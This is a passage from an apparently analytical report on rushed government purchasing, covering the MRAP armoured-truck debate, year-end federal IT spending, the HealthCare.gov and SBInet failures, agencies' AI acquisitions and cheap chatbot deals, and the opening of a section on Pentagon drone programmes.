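The strongest challenge to the programme came from the economists Chris Rohlfs and Ryan Sullivan. In *The Cost-Effectiveness of Armored Tactical Wheeled Vehicles for Overseas U.S. Army Operations* (2011), they studied roughly a fifth of the Army's battalions in one war zone over 71 months. They examined how each battalion's monthly deaths changed as it swapped one kind of vehicle for another, allowing for differences between units, places and months. They had to disguise the vehicles' names in the paper, but identified the heaviest as MRAPs in a later article.

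They counted a vehicle as worth its cost if it saved lives for no more than $7.5 million each, a common estimate of what society will pay to prevent one death. For infantry, replacing lightly protected vehicles with medium-armoured ones met this standard in their preferred estimates. Replacing the medium-armoured vehicles with $600,000 MRAPs did not, because deaths hardly fell any further.

Defenders of the MRAP replied with casualty rates. Lamb reports that by 2008 the proportion of troops killed or injured was 6 percent in MRAPs and 22 percent in armoured Humvees, and criticises the economists for ignoring the wounded. Franz Gayl, a Marine Corps scientist who had lobbied for the vehicles, cited figures in which similar bombs killed four or five soldiers in armoured Humvees for every one killed in an MRAP. He added that the trucks had forced insurgents to change tactics, an effect that a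 count of deaths per battalion might miss. Breaking Defense's *The Great MRAP Debate* (2012) sets out his case; its reporter had survived a 250-pound bomb in an MRAP.

Lamb's complaint about the wounded is only partly fair, since the 2011 paper did estimate the effect on injuries, but its results for MRAPs varied too much to be conclusive. Most of its estimates for deaths are also imprecise, so they are weak evidence that the MRAPs made no difference.

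The two sides may also be measuring different things. The Pentagon's supporters looked at what happened when a bomb hit a vehicle, while the economists looked at whether a battalion lost fewer soldiers overall. A truck can protect its crew very well and still save few lives if insurgents rarely attack it. In the economists' data, casualties peaked about four months before the first MRAPs began to arrive, and the average MRAP belonged to a unit that suffered casualties on far fewer days than units with medium vehicles did. A rough adjustment for this lowered the cost per life saved to between $1.4 million and $4.1 million, well within the economists' limit. They called this evidence "very suggestive", which is a fair description because the calculation assumes the trucks would have worked equally well in heavier fighting.

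The Pentagon weakened its case for MRAPs by exaggerating how many lives they saved. It first estimated as many as 40,000, several times the number of US troops who died in the Iraq and Afghanistan wars. It later estimated just over 2,000 in Afghanistan, according to USA Today's *Pentagon lowers the estimate of lives saved by MRAPs*. Gates said that nobody could determine the number but that he was certain it was in the thousands. By the economists' standard, the $45 billion programme would have to save 6,000 lives to be worthwhile, or fewer if prevented injuries also counted. The later estimate excludes Iraq, so it is not enough to determine whether the programme met that standard.

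The trucks probably protected their crews much better than Humvees did, but many arrived too late to save as many lives as they could have. Buying them sooner might have added more value than buying them more carefully.

### Could AI purchases work the same way?

The MRAP programme avoided technical risk by accepting only proven designs, while Warp Speed accepted that risk and spread it across several vaccines. Urgent buyers can therefore succeed with new technology if they don't depend on one version of it. Both programmes had a product whose performance officials could measure, a test that the supplier didn't control, several competing suppliers, and a point at which the buying would stop. Two successes can't prove that these conditions are enough, but the purchases of gowns in Britain and the G222 in Afghanistan each lacked at least one of them.

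Both programmes bought products whose performance could be measured. Vaccine trials compared illness among vaccinated and unvaccinated people, and blast tests used dummies to show whether a truck's occupants would have survived. Some AI products can be tested in a similar way. An agency can count the mistakes in transcripts of its hearings, and the Army can record how often a drone reaches its target while someone jams its signal. Measuring whether a general-purpose chatbot helps thousands of officials do better work is much harder. An agency could still do what the armoured-vehicle buyers did and choose a few essential tasks to judge the product on.

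Both programmes had an independent test. The FDA judged the vaccines, and the Army's evaluation centre, which was separate from the office buying the trucks, judged the trucks. Agencies buying AI often lack the experts to run such a test or, as with the disaster-planning tool, the contractual right to require one. A vaccine stays the same after its trial, but an AI company can change its model while the agency is using it, so the agency also needs the right to repeat the test.

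AI purchases look strongest on having rival suppliers. The Pentagon has agreements with four leading AI companies, much as the Marine Corps signed up nine truck makers. But the Corps began with four vehicles from each company and dropped the suppliers that failed. The four AI agreements provide the same protection only if officials give the companies the same tasks and use the results to decide who gets the larger orders. A short trial of all four products would be worth paying for as insurance, even if officials rejected three, but it would be avoidable waste to keep paying for all four indefinitely because nobody had compared them. Officials would also need to check prices, because having several bidders did not make that unnecessary in the truck purchase.

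Warp Speed had a clear end point because its contracts specified a number of doses. GAO's *HHS and DOD Transitioned Vaccine Responsibilities to HHS* (2022) reports that the partnership had dissolved and passed its work to the health department. The truck programme stopped buying in 2012 but had no plan for the vehicles it left behind. Software subscriptions have no natural end, and they become harder to cancel as staff organise their work around them. An agency can create an end point by paying for a fixed trial and requiring a new decision before renewal. Drones are more like the trucks, because the military will have to store, repair and eventually dispose of them. If Congress buys them with one-off money, those costs will again fall outside the budget that pays for the purchase.

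## Rushed government software: year-end contracts, HealthCare.gov and the border sensor network

Congress paid for the armoured trucks with one-off emergency money, but most agencies run on annual budgets and lose whatever they haven't committed by September 30, the end of the federal fiscal year. This causes a small spending rush every autumn, even without a war or epidemic, when officials buy a lot of computer systems. Those purchases and two expensive failures at the health and homeland security departments are the closest precedents for the AI software agencies are buying now.

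### The last week of September

The economists Liebman and Mahoney (2017), in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, sorted nearly every federal contract from fiscal years 2004 to 2009 by week, a total of 14.6 million contracts worth $2.6 trillion. Agencies spent 8.7 percent of the money in the last week of the fiscal year, 4.9 times the average for the other weeks.

The jump appeared at every major agency, from 3.6 percent of annual spending at the Transportation Department to 20.4 percent at the State Department. It was large for construction, furniture and IT, where officials can choose when to buy, and almost absent for fuel, because the law stops agencies from using this year's money to stock up for next year. One former procurement officer on the West Coast told the economists that he got a call at 9 p.m. every September 30, just after the fiscal year ended in the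 East, asking if he could use the three hours left in his time zone.

The year-end rush continued after the period covered by the earlier research. The Mercatus Center, a think tank at George Mason University, found that agencies spent 16.3 percent of their contract money in September over fiscal years 2003 to 2015, nearly twice the 8.3 percent they would have spent if spending were even across months.

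### Why expiring money lowers the bar

Liebman and Mahoney's 2013 working paper explains the year-end rush with a simple model. In October an agency doesn't know whether the year will bring an influenza outbreak or a jump in prices, so it holds some money back. If nothing goes wrong, it reaches September with a reserve it is about to lose.

Suppose an official could spend $5 million on a software upgrade that would bring the public $2 million of benefits. In March, a sensible official would turn it down because the money could do more good later in the year. By September 29, the budget is about to expire, and the official must choose between $2 million of benefits and nothing. Buying the upgrade then looks sensible to the agency, although it leaves taxpayers $3 million worse off.

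The economists call spending wasteful when the last dollar brings less benefit than it costs society to provide. This definition is broader than GAO's because it covers the upgrade in the example, which is neither careless nor useless but isn't worth its price.

Congress makes the problem worse. Officials fear that it will treat unspent money as proof that they need less next year, and it passes budgets late, which leaves agencies less time to plan. A delay of ten weeks, roughly the average from 2000 to 2009, raised the share of contract spending in the last quarter by about 2 percentage points, from a base of 27 percent.

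The year-end rush has only a modest effect on how officials award contracts. In the 2017 version of the study, the share of spending on competitions that attracted a single bidder rose by 1.3 percentage points in the last week of the fiscal year, from a base of about 20 percent. Awards made without competition hardly changed. Officials also used fewer cost-reimbursement contracts, possibly because these often need extra approvals. An auditor who looked only for missing competition or risky contract types would therefore miss most of the problem, which is that officials buy things they would have rejected earlier in the year.

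### Were the year-end projects worse?

To test quality, the economists used the IT Dashboard, a government website that rates large federal IT projects. Their sample was 686 projects under way in March 2010, with planned spending of $130 billion. Each project had a score from 0 to 10 that combined its cost, its schedule and an evaluation by the agency's chief information officer, the official in charge of its computer systems. The officer's evaluation replaced the combined score if it was lower. The economists counted a project as year-end if the agency signed its first contract in the last seven days of September.

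Projects scoring below 4 out of 10 accounted for 48.7 percent of last-week spending and 8.6 percent of spending in the rest of the year. In the working paper, the economists estimated that the odds of a lower score were 2.2 to 5.6 times higher for last-week spending, depending on which differences in year, agency and type of project they allowed for. *Use it or lose it* (2017), a summary by the journal's publisher, the American Economic Association, gives the figure for the final version as at least 2.3 times.

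That summary also reports that 25.79 percent of projects from the last week received the lowest scores, compared with 3.04 percent of the others, but these are shares of spending. Counting projects, 10.6 percent of the last-week group scored below 4, compared with 5.7 percent of the rest. About ten last-week projects scored below 4, and they took nearly half of the group's money. When every project counts equally, the odds of a lower score are about 1.8 times higher for the last-week group. Quality is still lower, but the largest differences depend on a few very large failures.

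The gap also comes entirely from the chief information officers' evaluations. Year-end projects were no more likely than others to run late or go over budget. Agencies can reset a project's targets after missing them, so cost and schedule scores may not reflect problems that an officer would notice. But an officer might also rate a project lower because they remember that it began in a September rush.

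The economists tested for this bias by comparing officers who had been at their agency for more than three years with newer ones, and concluded that the results were similar. The estimated gap was larger among the long-serving officers, as would be expected if memory affected the scores, but both estimates are too imprecise to settle the matter. The economists had stronger evidence against another explanation, that bad contracting offices leave everything until September. Year-end projects still scored lower than others from the same office, although the economists could identify the office for only about 40 percent of projects.

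Later data point the other way. In *Year-End Federal Spending and Government Waste* (2018), Fichtner and Albanese examined 208 projects from fiscal years 2014 to 2017. The 57 whose first contract dated from September had an average officer rating of 4.11 out of 5, slightly better than the 3.90 for the rest, and differed little on cost or schedule. Fichtner had campaigned against year-end spending rules, so he had no obvious interest in finding this.

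The two studies are hard to compare because Fichtner and Albanese looked at the last month instead of the last week and didn't control for agency or type of project. Liebman and Mahoney also found lower scores for the last month, though, so the longer window can't fully explain the different results. The ratings are also doubtful, because GAO found in 2016 that officers had understated the risk of 19 of the 25 Pentagon projects it checked. The year-end rush is well established and probably lowers quality, but the effect could be anywhere from slight to severe.

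### The department that could save

In 1992 Congress gave the Justice Department special permission to carry over unspent money for up to five years and spend it on IT. If expiring money causes the year-end rush, the department's IT spending should be steadier than other agencies', and its other spending should follow the same pattern as theirs.

| Share of annual contract spending in the last week | IT | Everything else |
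|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | 3.4 percent | 9.3 percent |
| Other agencies | 12.1 percent | 8.5 percent |

The figures fit this prediction closely. The Justice Department rushed its other purchases as much as other agencies did, so a generally more careful culture can't explain its steadier IT spending.

The evidence on quality is much thinner. The American Economic Association's summary says that the department keeps up its project quality at the end of the year, but only one of the department's 15 rated projects dated from the last week of the year. That project had the department's highest score, 8.3, which is encouraging but proves very little.

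Liebman and Mahoney also used their model to estimate the value of letting more agencies keep unspent money. They found that Congress could then cut agency budgets by 13 percent and still get the same value. Letting agencies use the money for only four extra months would achieve 90 percent of the gain. These figures come from simulations tuned to match the same disputed quality ratings, so 13 percent isn't a measured loss rate. The simulations also assume that Congress won't take the savings back, which may be too hopeful. In 2008, Senator Tom Coburn criticised the Justice Department for keeping billions of dollars instead of returning them to taxpayers.

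### HealthCare.gov

An expiring budget forces officials to sign a contract by a certain date. HealthCare.gov had a harder deadline because the finished site had to work by its opening date. The Affordable Care Act of March 2010 required online marketplaces for comparing and buying health insurance to be running by January 2014. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the big public health insurance programmes, had to build one for every state that didn't build its own. To give people time to choose a plan, the health department set the opening for October 1, 2013.

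GAO's *Healthcare.gov* (2014) examines the two main systems behind the website: a marketplace that handled applications, plans and payments to insurers, and a data hub that checked applicants' details against government records. CMS ordered both in September 2011 under an existing contract with 16 approved companies. Only those companies could compete, and four bid for each system. GAO thought using the existing contract was a reasonable way to save time.

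When CMS signed the contracts for HealthCare.gov, it didn't know how many states would use the federal marketplace or how many people would enrol, and officials were still writing the rules that the software had to apply. It therefore agreed to reimburse the suppliers' costs and pay a fixed fee on top, which meant that the government paid for each of the many changes CMS made. After the contractor had spent months on the screens that users would see, CMS redesigned them. It also told the contractor to buy about $60 million of hardware and software that another company was supposed to provide.

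| System | First commitment | Later commitment | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketplace | $55.7 million (Sept 2011) | $209.6 million (Feb 2014) | 3.8 times |
| Data hub | $29.9 million (Sept 2011) | $84.5 million (Sept 2013) | 2.8 times |
| Replacement contract for the marketplace | $91 million (Jan 2014) | Over $175 million (June 2014) | 1.9 times |

CMS staff also ordered work they had no authority to order. GAO found about 40 cases, worth over $30 million, in which staff told contractors to add features or buy software without the knowledge of the contracting officer, the only person who could change the contract's terms.

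The schedule slipped, but the opening date stayed fixed, so CMS cut into the time for testing. It moved the final readiness check from March 2013 to September, a few weeks before the launch. In March, CMS had estimated in its own documents that only 65 percent of the marketplace would be finished by then. It postponed the part that paid insurers and carried out only some of the final check. It opened the site on October 1 without confirming that it met its performance requirements, and many people couldn't use it.

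CMS complained in writing about the quality of the contractor's work in April, but decided not to withhold any fees before the launch because it wanted everyone to concentrate on the deadline. It eventually refused to pay only about $267,000, or 2 percent of the $12.5 million in fees the contractor received. The Army had been just as reluctant to withhold money from its fuel supplier in Iraq.

### SBInet

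SBInet was a network of towers with cameras, radar and other sensors. The Department of Homeland Security planned to extend it along the Mexican border so that agents could use a single screen to follow anyone crossing. The department hired Boeing in September 2006 and soon ordered a prototype covering 28 miles of the border in Arizona, for delivery the following June. The prototype arrived months late, and rain set off its radar. The Border Patrol agents who had to use it had little say in its design.

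The department then had several years to do better, but GAO reported in January 2010 that testers had found about 1,300 defects in 17 months, generally faster than Boeing could fix them. Many of the test procedures were rewritten while the tests were running. The department's own programme office complained to Boeing that some changes seemed intended to get the system through the test rather than to establish whether it worked.

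The homeland security secretary, Janet Napolitano, cancelled SBInet in January 2011, after the government had spent about $1 billion on it. The network covered 53 miles of a border almost 2,000 miles long. That is roughly $19 million a mile, although the total includes design costs that a longer network would have spread over more miles. The Border Patrol kept using the existing towers, so not all of the money was wasted.

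### Haste or weak skills?

Some of HealthCare.gov's faults came from its timetable. An earlier GAO review had found that planning a purchase like this could take more than two years before an agency invited bids, and CMS had 15 months. CMS therefore chose suppliers before it had settled the requirements, accepted a contract that left the government paying for the changes, and shortened testing.

Other faults were older than the project. GAO had criticised CMS's control of its contracts in 2007 and again in 2009. Health department policy required a written strategy covering the risks of any major IT purchase, but CMS wasn't preparing one for any of its major projects, rushed or not. Its guidance on who could give instructions to contractors dated from 2006 and didn't spell out the limits of that authority. The contractors had to give CMS a plan for checking the quality of their work, but officials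 weren't sure whether they had received it until staff found a copy in June 2014, eight months after the launch. Haste and inexperience both contributed to CMS's decision to switch to Agile, a method of building software in short stages. Agile promised to save time, and CMS staff had little experience of it.

The data hub helps separate the two causes, because CMS bought it on the same day as the marketplace, with the same kind of contract and the same deadline. The hub was simpler, and CMS had already built a prototype and knew much better what it wanted. Its costs still almost tripled, but it needed far less rework in the second year than the marketplace did. Clear requirements seem to have reduced the damage without preventing it.

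Haste is a weaker explanation for SBInet's problems. The department hurried the prototype, but the testing problems continued for years afterwards, with no public launch date to meet. With enough engineers of its own, the department could have insisted on fixed test procedures and stopped the work sooner. The Marine Corps bought its armoured trucks under far more pressure, but the Army's separate evaluation centre judged whether they worked.

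GAO mostly advised CMS to fix these older weaknesses by writing the strategies, using the quality plans, making clear who could instruct contractors and getting approval before moving to the next stage. According to GAO, the health department had carried out all five recommendations by 2016. None would have added many weeks to a two-year project.

### The rescue

After the failed launch, the government brought in a small group of outside engineers, including some from technology companies such as Google, to work with the contractors. The Washington Times (2014) reported that the effort had worked by December. GAO found that the marketplace contract included just over $708,000 for outside experts to assess the system and deal with its performance problems, and $1.5 million to expand its capacity from 50 terabytes to 400. Together, these amounts were about 1 percent of what CMS had committed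 to the marketplace.

If a few good engineers could make HealthCare.gov usable in two months, the original schedule wasn't hopeless and lack of money wasn't the problem. CMS had lacked people who could see what was wrong with the software and decide what to fix first. This suggests that weak skills did more harm than haste, since the engineers who fixed the site were in an even greater hurry than the people who built it.

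The team that rescued HealthCare.gov had an easier job than its original builders in some respects. They were repairing an existing system, and real users were showing them where it broke. The government by then cared more about the website than almost anything else, which made it easier to get decisions. They also repaired only the part the public could see. When the marketplace contract ended in February 2014, only one of its three main parts was complete. Fierce Healthcare's *GAO report cites lack of planning, oversight for HealthCare.gov* says that in April the site reportedly still had no process for paying insurers. The replacement contractor was supposed to finish the work, and its costs nearly doubled in five months.

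A few experts therefore couldn't have replaced the long work of building the marketplace, but they could have told CMS much earlier how bad the site's condition was. The agency was already predicting an unfinished system in March 2013. A review then, at the same cost as the later one, would have left six months to simplify the site or open it in fewer states first.

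## AI models and tools for federal agencies

Agencies buying AI report the same shortage of technical experts that hurt HealthCare.gov. The best evidence comes from GAO's April 2026 review of AI acquisitions, which examines individual purchases closely and shows which earlier mistakes agencies are repeating. The review doesn't estimate how much money agencies lost on these purchases, so it gives no loss rate to compare with those for Afghanistan or the pandemic.

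### Thirteen purchases

GAO's auditors examined 13 AI purchases, with four at the Defense Department, four at Homeland Security, three at Veterans Affairs (VA) and two at the General Services Administration (GSA). They read 44 contracts and agreements that the agencies signed between September 2018 and February 2025, and interviewed the officials responsible. They chose the purchases for variety, from facial matching at airports to targeting for combat vehicles, so the sample can't represent federal AI buying as a whole. The list of common problems comes mostly from the officials, who may be more willing to mention slow rules and a shortage of experts than their own mistakes.

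Some agencies acquired AI because a supplier included it in another product. GSA bought software to track building maintenance, and the supplier added a customer-service chatbot that GSA had not requested. The VA similarly acquired AI as part of a medical software product. Agencies can get new features quickly this way, but a contract written without AI in mind may not protect them if costs rise or the model becomes less reliable. It also gives officials no agreed standard for deciding whether the tool has failed.

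The military's Maven programme, which analyses images to find possible targets for people to assess, began without properly documented requirements because officials wanted new tools fast. They later found they couldn't hold suppliers to the weekly deliveries the programme depended on. Much the same thing had happened at HealthCare.gov, but Maven's managers wrote firmer requirements into later contracts. They also gave several companies small contracts to test their products before buying more, as the Marine Corps had done with its armoured trucks.

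A shortage of experts weakens a purchase before anyone signs a contract. VA officials buying a tool to help assess benefits claims had trouble writing criteria for comparing the bids because too few of them understood the technology. Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency finished some purchasing tasks late because it couldn't get enough time from data scientists.

Officials at all five agencies GAO interviewed, including the Commerce Department, found AI prices hard to understand. For one Army combat vehicle, companies proposed licence fees of around $300,000 per vehicle per year for targeting software, which would have cost more than $500 million a year on top of the price of the vehicles. The Army could calculate that total by multiplying the price per vehicle by the size of its fleet, and it refused, so a control worked in this case. Staff on another Army project told GAO that buyers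 often budget for training a model but forget the computing power needed to keep it running.

### The veterans' survey tool

The VA's SoKat Suicidal Ideation Engine was meant to detect signs of suicidal thoughts in veterans' survey responses and alert crisis responders. After looking at products in GSA's catalogue of approved suppliers and elsewhere, officials decided to have a tool built and awarded a new contract to a single company. They retired the tool in January 2023, before it had gone into regular use, because it didn't improve enough on what the VA already had to justify the extra cost.

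GAO doesn't report what the VA spent, but officials ended the project well. They compared the tool with the existing alternatives and stopped paying for it, whereas the generals in Helmand didn't stop paying for their unwanted command centre. If the VA knew from the start that the idea might not work, its spending was closer to the vaccine programme's insurance than to avoidable waste.

The VA wasted what it had learned because officials didn't record why the tool fell short, even though the department had several other AI purchases aimed at preventing suicide. A few pages of notes might have helped another team avoid the same problems.

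The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) made a similar mistake with software that assesses disaster damage from aerial images. Staff told the supplier that the model had difficulty distinguishing types of dwelling, but they kept no record for colleagues who might use the same contract. FEMA had also failed to secure the data rights it needed to share the results with state and federal partners. It still kept the supplier for another 12 months.

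By February 2026 FEMA had retired that software and the disaster-planning tool for which it couldn't require the supplier to run tests. That brought the number of ended purchases to three of 13, which isn't a failure rate because GAO doesn't explain why FEMA dropped its two, and agencies should expect some experiments to fail. The four agencies agreed to start collecting lessons systematically, which their policies had never required. Homeland Security promised to update its guidance by July 2026.

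### Chatbots for a dollar

GSA launched the OneGov programme in April 2025 to negotiate with technology companies for the whole government, instead of each agency bargaining through resellers. That August GSA (2025) announced that agencies could buy ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organisations, for $1 per agency. Anthropic also offered its Claude models for $1. Google charged 47 cents per agency for its Gemini tools, and in September xAI offered its Grok models for 42 cents, which GSA called the lowest price so far.

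Agencies took up the offers quickly, placing more than 120 orders by May 2026 and giving about 3.4 million people access, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending*. GSA's figure doesn't show how many of those people used the tools more than once. OpenAI counted over a million users, but that includes state and local governments.

GSA defends OneGov mainly on price. Laura Stanton, then the acting head of its purchasing arm, argued that agencies that buy separately duplicate each other's purchases, accept inconsistent terms and lose bargaining power. By September 2026 GSA put the programme's savings at nearly $1.7 billion, including $1.4 billion from AI tools for about 3.5 million federal employees.

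The $1.4 billion savings figure works out to $400 per employee. If GSA measured the savings against normal prices, the figure assumes that agencies would otherwise have paid full price to give nearly every employee a chatbot, which they almost certainly would not have done. In the Brookings count, all AI contracts outside the Defense Department had a combined ceiling of only about $1.1 billion over 30 months. The discounts were real, but agencies probably would not have spent most of the $1.4 billion anyway.

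A better argument for the deals is that they were cheap trials. Testing armoured trucks cost the Marine Corps millions of dollars, whereas agencies could try four leading AI products for a few dollars. The trials were useful only if agencies compared the products on the same work and recorded the results. GSA did some of this for USAi, its platform that gives agencies access to several companies' models. GSA runs a set of tests on the models over time, partly to see whether new versions justify their often much higher prices.

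In *Discount AI Brings Premium Risks To Public Procurement*, Nina-Simone Edwards (2025) warned that the dollar deals would make the government dependent on a few companies and that a breach at one of them could expose sensitive data. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, argued in a March 2026 paper that the true costs come later, once staff rely on a tool and the agency has less power to negotiate. She pointed out that the government's purchasing rules include a warning about suppliers that bid below cost to win a contract.

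### What renewal costs

| Supplier | Introductory price | When it ended | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 per agency | September 30, 2026 | Half off usage charges until the end of 2028 |
| Anthropic | $1 | October 31, 2026, after a one-month extension | 40 percent off usage charges |
| Google | $0.47 per agency | Extended twice, to February 28, 2027 | Not announced |
| GSA's USAi platform | Free | About September 1, 2026 | A platform fee plus usage charges |

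*OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* (FedScoop) gives the terms for OpenAI, and *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (Will, 2026) gives those for Google. Google's reseller had earlier said that customers would have to renew at a per-user price. *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says* (Will, 2026) reported that GSA hadn't given details of the new platform fee.

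OpenAI and Anthropic now charge by the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes, and neither requires an agency to spend a minimum amount. This should reduce the familiar waste of idle licences, because agencies pay only for what they use. GSA chose usage pricing for USAi because it expected most employees to use the platform lightly.

But agencies can no longer tell in advance what they will pay. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) cites the analyst firm Gartner, which found that suppliers don't clearly explain how they count and bill tokens. Another firm, Forrester, warned that a few heavy users can account for a disproportionate share of the bill. The discounts are percentages, so an agency's costs still depend on the companies' list prices and on how much its staff use the tools. Falling model prices may lower those costs.

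The introductory year should have made forecasting easier. In December 2025 Greg Barbaccia, then the government's chief information officer, said he expected the companies to base renewal prices on each agency's recorded use. An agency that studied those records knows roughly how much it uses in a normal month and can set spending limits. An agency that handed out accounts without checking how they were used is as badly informed as Britain's PPE buyers were.

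### Can agencies leave?

In October 2026, with Anthropic's $1 offer about to end, the health department announced that it would give the company a contract without competition. Alder (2026), in *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition*, reports that the department had rolled out Claude to its staff ten months earlier, and that it called the award a stopgap until it could hold a competition. The department argued that only Claude could meet its needs, including chat, drafting, summarising and data analysis.

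Every leading chatbot performs those tasks. Tillipman told Alder that the notice looked like an admission of dependence, and that not wanting the trouble of switching isn't a normal reason to avoid competition. The department's own record supports her, because it could evidently switch when ordered to. Earlier in the year, the department's Food and Drug Administration had begun moving its Elsa chatbot from Claude to Google's Gemini after the White House banned Anthropic's products across the government.

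Tillipman doubts that the dollar deals tie agencies to one product technically, as an old database might. She distinguishes this from habit, where staff get used to a tool, store their projects in it and resist moving. An agency can break such habits, though doing so can be expensive. A stopgap contract is therefore defensible if a real competition follows soon, but the department hasn't yet shown that one will.

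Free technology can lead to lasting costs for agencies, as an earlier Microsoft offer showed. After a series of cyberattacks in the early 2020s, the Biden administration asked technology companies for help. Microsoft pledged $150 million of technical services and a free security upgrade for government customers. ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, found that agencies that installed the upgrade had little choice but to pay higher subscription fees after the trial, because changing supplier would have been slow and costly. A former Microsoft salesperson called the plan "successful beyond what any of us could have imagined". Microsoft said its only goal was to meet an urgent government request for better security.

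The comparison probably overstates the danger for chatbots. Removing a security product from thousands of computers can leave an agency exposed, but a clerk who drafts letters with Claude can easily switch to ChatGPT. OpenAI and Anthropic also replaced their dollar deals with discounts and no minimum spending, gentler terms than the critics feared. But agencies are starting to connect AI tools to their own records and applications, and the health department listed access to applications among its reasons for keeping Claude. The more of these connections an agency builds around one company's product, the harder that product becomes to replace, as in the Microsoft case.

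### Who checks the sellers' claims?

Regulators have caught some companies exaggerating what their AI can do. In November 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive marketing, accused Evolv Technologies of overstating how well its AI scanners detected weapons and ignored harmless objects. The settlement let some schools cancel their multi-year contracts for the scanners. In 2025 the commission accused Workado of advertising its detector of AI-written text as 98 percent accurate when testing had found it 53 percent accurate on general writing. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission fined two investment firms a total of $400,000 for claiming to use AI in ways they didn't.

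The deceived buyers in these cases were not federal agencies, so the cases can't show how often agencies pay for false claims. They do show that an exaggerated claim can be simple enough to check, since anyone with a few hundred sample documents could have tested Workado's detector before paying for it.

Agencies could run such tests themselves. In April 2025 the White House budget office encouraged them to try AI products before awarding contracts and to use test data that the supplier can't see, because a company that knows the questions can tune its product to answer them. But officials at the government's standards institute told GAO that no universal tests exist because AI products vary so much. Each agency therefore has to design tests around its own work, and agencies say they lack the experts to do that.

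Agencies rely on FedRAMP, a central programme created in 2011, to vet the security of cloud services, including those that now deliver AI. ProPublica reports that Microsoft spent five years seeking approval for GCC High, a major cloud product. FedRAMP eventually approved it despite serious doubts about its security, partly because the programme lacked the resources to continue the review. Since then, the Trump administration's cost-cutting has left FedRAMP with what the programme describes as an absolute minimum of support staff.

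Outside assessors fill some of the gap, but the companies they assess pay them. A former FedRAMP reviewer said two assessors had recommended GCC High although they couldn't examine it fully. One firm denied this and the other didn't respond. FedRAMP had set up a private channel for assessors to raise concerns they were reluctant to put in reports their clients would read. Lenders in the pandemic paycheck programme had a similar conflict of interest.

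GSA, which runs FedRAMP, says the programme now has stronger oversight and that professional auditors who meet its standards have no inherent conflict of interest when the companies they assess pay them. The arrangement isn't unusual, since companies also pay their own financial auditors. But it needs central reviewers who can challenge weak assessments, and GSA has fewer of them just as agencies are adopting AI. GSA says FedRAMP provides the information and agencies judge the risk, but many agencies don't have the staff to do so.

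### When the government cuts off its own supplier

In 2026 the government itself twice disrupted agencies' access to a supplier. Discussions of vendor lock-in usually concern a different problem, a supplier that raises its prices.

The first case began with a contract dispute in which Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. After months of failed negotiations, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth used two separate laws to designate the company a national security supply-chain risk in March. President Trump also banned Anthropic's products across the government, and Hegseth ordered military contractors to stop doing business with the company.

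The courts have since split. In August a federal judge in California struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's views, according to Kelley (2026), *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. The judge also blocked the government-wide ban. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. The majority accepted that a model with too many restrictions might shut down in the middle of a military operation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic, which says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, has asked the full court to reconsider. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to do so.

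Agencies have had to plan around rules that changed several times in one year. *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (Alder, 2026) reports that the commerce secretary suggested in September that the company and the president were getting on well, while the Pentagon kept its designation of Anthropic. Contractors have a harder choice because many serve both military and civilian customers. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers suggested that contractors consider dropping Anthropic's products altogether.

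The second disruption was shorter and more sudden. On June 12 the government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic switched off both models for every customer, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The firm advised AI companies and their customers to consider whether they needed to check users' nationality, which suggests why a partial shutdown would have been difficult. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that the Commerce Department lifted the controls after Anthropic added safeguards. Access returned on July 1, 19 days after the order.

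It is unclear how much either episode harmed agencies, but both could have been worse. The Pentagon had signed agreements with three other AI companies in July 2025, so it lost only one of its four suppliers, and the June order covered only two models. An agency whose benefits system or emergency hotline ran on Fable 5 alone would have been harmed much more. Having several suppliers was useful here, as it was for the vaccine buyers, although the threat was political rather than scientific.

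Agencies could not have stopped the export order with a contract clause, but they can make it easier to switch vendors. In its 2025 guidance, the budget office tells them to seek AI products whose data and models they can transfer, and to write protection against vendor lock-in into their contracts. Because the new usage pricing has no minimum purchase, an agency can also keep a second company's model available as a backup and pay only when it uses it. The main expense is the staff time needed to test the backup on the agency's real tasks often enough to know that it works.

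## The Pentagon's expansion of autonomous weapons

The government wants to expand its drone purchases faster than any other AI purchases, and a fleet of drones is harder to give up than a chatbot subscription. For fiscal year 2027, the Pentagon asked Congress to raise the budget of its main drone office from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion, about 240 times as much. The requested budget is more than seven times what the Brookings researchers found the whole government had committed to contracts labelled as AI over 30 months.

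The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Its drone spending also pays for machines that leave the decision to attack to a person, and for software that lets one operator direct many of them.

### Replicator

The current push began in August 2023, when Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, announced an initiative called Replicator. She wanted the military to field thousands of drones within 18 to 24 months to offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops. The drones were to be "attritable", meaning cheap enough that commanders could afford to lose them. The Pentagon planned to spend about $1 billion over two years. The administration had already sent Congress its budget request for the first of those years, so officials took some of the money from other programmes.

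By the deadline in August 2025, the military had received hundreds of drones instead of thousands, according to press reports. The Wall Street Journal reported that some models were unreliable and that others were too expensive or too slow to build in the numbers the Pentagon needed. Officials also struggled to find software that could control large groups of drones from different manufacturers.

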